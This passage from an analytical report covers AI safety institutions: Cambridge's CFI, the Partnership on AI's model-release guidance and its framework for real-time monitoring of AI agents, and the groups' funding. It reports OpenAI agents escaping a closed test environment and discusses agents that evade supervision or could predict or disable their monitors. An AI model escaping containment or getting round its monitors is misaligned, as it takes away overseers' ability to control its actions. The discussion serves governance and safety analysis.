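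CFI opened in October 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, which was meant to last ten years. It now looks more like an ordinary university department. It has a master's programme, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists Claire Benn, an associate professor, as the programme's director. According to the institute, Lucius Caviola, an assistant professor in social science, handles CFI's admissions. Ó hÉigeartaigh had wanted CFI to offer lasting careers. Teaching posts do this better than research posts that end with a grant, although people who teach have less time for research.

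Cambridge has moved its evaluation work from simulated arenas to commercial products. Its researchers contribute to the AI Agent Index, a project with MIT, Stanford and other universities that examines what developers disclose about 30 leading AI agents. An agent here is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account. The latest edition, which covers public information up to the end of 2025, found that many developers publish safety tests of their models but very few publish tests of the agents they build from those models.

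The gap matters because a model's behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do when it can browse the web and spend a user's money. The same test could reveal a shopping agent that discriminates or one that evades supervision, so the Index is useful to both sides of the 2015 debate. But the Index measures disclosure, and a company may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long report on a test that misses the main danger.

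CFI has kept both concerns, as its founders promised, but has continued to shift its emphasis towards justice and present-day harm. It is unlikely to return to its 2015 emphasis under its new leadership.

### PAI's rules for releasing models

PAI published its first rules for general-purpose AI, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, in London on 24 October 2023 (Partnership on AI, 2023), a week before governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss the most capable systems. The rules apply to foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and other companies then adapt to many uses. They filled a large gap, because PAI's 2021 recommendations on risky research did not cover product releases.

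The guidance has 22 guidelines. A developer's duties depend on the type of model and the method of release, with more duties for more capable models and wider access. A music generator counts as "specialised", GPT-4 and the chatbots of 2023 as "advanced", and models well beyond the current state of the art as "frontier". A developer may publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, offer access only through its own service, release the model for research, or keep it inside the company.

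| Model and release | What PAI asks of the developer |
|---|---|
| Specialised, open to download | Ten guidelines, including safety tests, documentation and pay above the local living wage for workers who label data. Monitoring after release is optional. |
| Frontier, through the developer's service | All 22 guidelines, including forecasts of the model's abilities before development, outside testing and continuous monitoring. |
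| Frontier, open to download | No list of guidelines. Developers should begin with staged release and restricted access. |
| Frontier, kept inside the company | A separate checklist, which PAI added later. |

Each guideline has minimum practices and further recommended ones. For a frontier model, the minimum includes a "pre-systems card", which sets out the planned data, tests and safety procedures before research begins. The recommended practices include a written "safety case" that explains why the model is safe enough to develop. Russell wants governments to require something similar before release, with a numerical threshold, whereas PAI left it to the developer.

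Three of the frontier category's four criteria compare a model with others of its time. This is a weakness, because a company that merely matched a rival's dangerous model might place its own in the lower category. The fourth, which covers models that can carry out commands or act directly in the world, has become much more important. The leading systems of 2026 are frontier models by that standard, because developers sell them as agents.

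Tim Boucher, a blogger, tried combining a frontier model with open release on the Partnership on AI (PAI) website and described the result as a fancier way of telling him not to do it. That is a fair description, and it makes the guidance least useful to the developers who most need help. But PAI's reason, according to a note on its website, was that a developer cannot withdraw a model once other people have copied its weights, so any mistake would be permanent.

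Loss of control is hard to find in the guidance. A diagram sorts 16 risks by whether they are known or speculative, and by whether they come from the model or its uses. They include bias, invented facts, disinformation, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. None involves a system that pursues its own ends or resists correction, although PAI notes that the diagram is incomplete. The omission is odd for rules about frontier models in the autumn of 2023, when politicians were openly discussing the subject. A developer who followed all 22 guidelines would probably still test for loss of control, because one of them is to search for new and speculative risks. PAI's tenets had similarly allowed for the problem without naming it.

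Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* later added checklists for three situations. One covers frontier models that a company uses internally or builds into its products without releasing them directly to the public. PAI expected this practice to become more common. The practice matters for loss of control because an AI system can escape from a laboratory before its release, as OpenAI's agents did.

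### Watching AI agents at work

PAI came closest to the loss-of-control problem in 2025. That year it turned to agents, with a small initial grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and began forming a new steering committee on AI safety, according to Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*. An agent can act on its mistakes, so it may book the wrong restaurant where a chatbot would only suggest it, and in a bank or a hospital its mistakes could do far more damage.

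The main result was the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose 13 contributors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities. The paper proposes automatic monitors that follow an agent as it works, detect anything unusual, and either stop the agent or alert a person. It bases the amount of monitoring an agent needs on three factors.

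| Factor | Needs more monitoring | Needs less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Handles private financial data or changes critical code | Schedules meetings or summarises documents |
| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the action | Moves money, deletes records or sends messages | Works in a closed test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Chooses its own tools, plans at length and remembers earlier sessions | Follows fixed steps with a fixed set of tools |

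An agent that pays a company's bills handles financial data and makes payments that are hard to recover, so a monitor should check each payment before it goes out. An agent that only summarises invoices needs much less monitoring. The contributors wanted checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps, because no single check catches everything. They borrowed the idea of layered checks from safety-critical industries, which PAI had also used as the model for its incident database.

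Madhulika Srikumar, who leads PAI's safety programme and contributed to the report, gave the best argument for this approach. Srikumar argued in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that rules limiting what an agent may do can only prevent failures that somebody foresaw, whereas monitoring can catch the others. Srikumar also sits on CSER's advisory board, which links PAI's safety work directly to people who study human extinction.

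The contributors themselves raised cost as one objection. Agents are already expensive to run, and monitoring may roughly double the cost. A badly adjusted monitor may also raise so many false alarms that people stop checking them.

The escape of OpenAI's agents from a closed test environment in July 2026 exposed a more serious problem. The framework treats work in such an environment as reversible, which counts in favour of lighter monitoring. But actions there are reversible only while the agent is contained, and a sufficiently capable agent may be able to escape. The other two factors would still have called for close monitoring, because the agents were testing hacking skills and could plan for themselves. However, the framework is mainly about agents that fail at their task, and these agents were succeeding at theirs by means that nobody wanted. Such agents must also be unable to predict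 or disable their monitor.

### Human connection and shared prosperity

The agent work is a small part of what the Partnership on AI plans to do. In 2026 it adopted a new strategic plan with five priorities for 2027 to 2031. The plan concerns trust among the companies that build, supply and use AI, and it stresses human connection, well-being and shared prosperity.

"Human connection" covers what happens when people treat AI as a companion or adviser. In March 2026 PAI held a two-day meeting on suicide prevention with AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience. It is now writing guidance on how chatbots should respond to someone in a mental health crisis, according to Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection*. PAI plans a first version for late 2026 and a final one for 2027. Because the companies and their critics all want fewer suicides, PAI may avoid the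 deadlock it had over facial recognition.

In 2023, the Partnership on AI (PAI) published guidelines for shared prosperity, which means spreading AI's economic gains. At its forum in Geneva in July 2026, speakers reported that AI had raised productivity in call centres by 14 to 15 percent, but wages had not kept pace. They also described successes for workers, including protections that a writers' guild had won through collective bargaining, according to PAI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026).

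PAI has therefore kept both concerns but still works mostly on the near-term one. Its safety programme is closer to the loss-of-control problem than SafeLife was, because it deals with real agents and how to stop them. Yet PAI put companionship and wages first in its priorities for the next five years, just as the risk of losing control was becoming easier to demonstrate.

Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, has given safety more weight in public. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compared AI policy with regulating road safety without speed limits or crash tests. She wanted governments to build a shared scientific basis for AI policy, as they did for aviation in 1944. According to GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026), she called in September for stronger independent evaluation of AI systems and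 said that the remaining difficulty was putting known answers into practice. Her claim holds for documentation and incident reports, but less so for loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what would work.

### Evidence of PAI's influence

PAI has grown to more than 150 member organisations in over 20 countries. The members listed in its *Annual Report 2025* include CHAI, CFI, FLI and AI Now, which together span the whole of the 2015 debate, as well as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic, one of the companies whose decisions matter most, is not a member, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat on PAI's first board when he worked at OpenAI.

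The best evidence that members act on PAI's advice concerns synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. PAI published a framework for labelling and sharing such material in February 2023 with ten supporters. Eighteen organisations have since submitted accounts of how they applied it, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). These accounts take more effort than signing a set of principles and give outsiders something to check, but they may omit failures because the organisations were describing their own conduct.

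Outside judgements of PAI's work are scarcer. Several American government bodies, including the standards agency NIST and the Department of Labor, cited its policy work in 2024. PAI also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In July 2026 Finlay co-led a session on safe and trustworthy AI at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These examples show that officials consider PAI worth consulting, but it is harder to establish whether PAI changed their decisions.

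PAI seems to recognise the problem. Finlay said in July, according to a PAI press release, that the field of responsible AI "does not lack principles" but lacks proof that anyone follows them. To remedy this, PAI announced a website where organisations will record what they have done, due to open to the public in spring 2027, and an annual report on whether those actions had any effect. These plans directly address the complaint of Access Now, which left in 2020 because it saw no sign that PAI changed companies' behaviour. The website relies on voluntary reporting, so the plans will work only if organisations disclose information that embarrasses them.

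The assessors will also have to judge companies that help fund PAI. Companies supplied 53 percent of its revenue in 2025 and foundations the rest. PAI has some protection against pressure. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, and the directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says companies' main contributions go to PAI as a whole, so they cannot pay for a favourable study. Companies could still stop contributing.

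### The centres' resources

All three institutions are small. PAI, the only one that files its own public accounts, spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023. Its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million in that time, then rose slightly in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. The table compares the available figures with those for a government programme and the cost of a leading model, but they cover different periods and purposes, so they show only the rough scale.

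| Organisation or project | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | More than $11 million over five years | Open Philanthropy's renewal grant, 2021 |
| CFI | £10 million over ten years | The Leverhulme Trust's founding grant |
| PAI | $8.4 million in 2024 | All its spending |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Research grants, with 60 projects in the first round |
| One leading AI model | Nearly $500 million | Cost of development in 2026 |

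The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project with a group of partners. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as work to make AI follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. This definition is very close to the long-term half of the 2015 agenda. The project is several times as large as FLI's first round of grants for that agenda.

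The leading AI companies do not publish comparable figures for their spending on safety. OpenAI gave an indication in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team that would work on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team the following May. CHAI, CFI and PAI together spend about $12 million a year, roughly a fortieth of the cost of one leading model. A company that spent a tenth of a model's cost on making it safe would therefore spend four times the three centres' combined annual budget on that model alone.

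Money also determines what each kind of institution can study. Outsiders can examine a company's strongest model before release only if the company gives them access, and CHAI could not afford to train such a model to test Russell's ideas. The Agent Index had to rely largely on what developers chose to publish. The centres' advantage is that they can report an awkward result without delaying a product of their own, though PAI is less free to do so than the two university centres.
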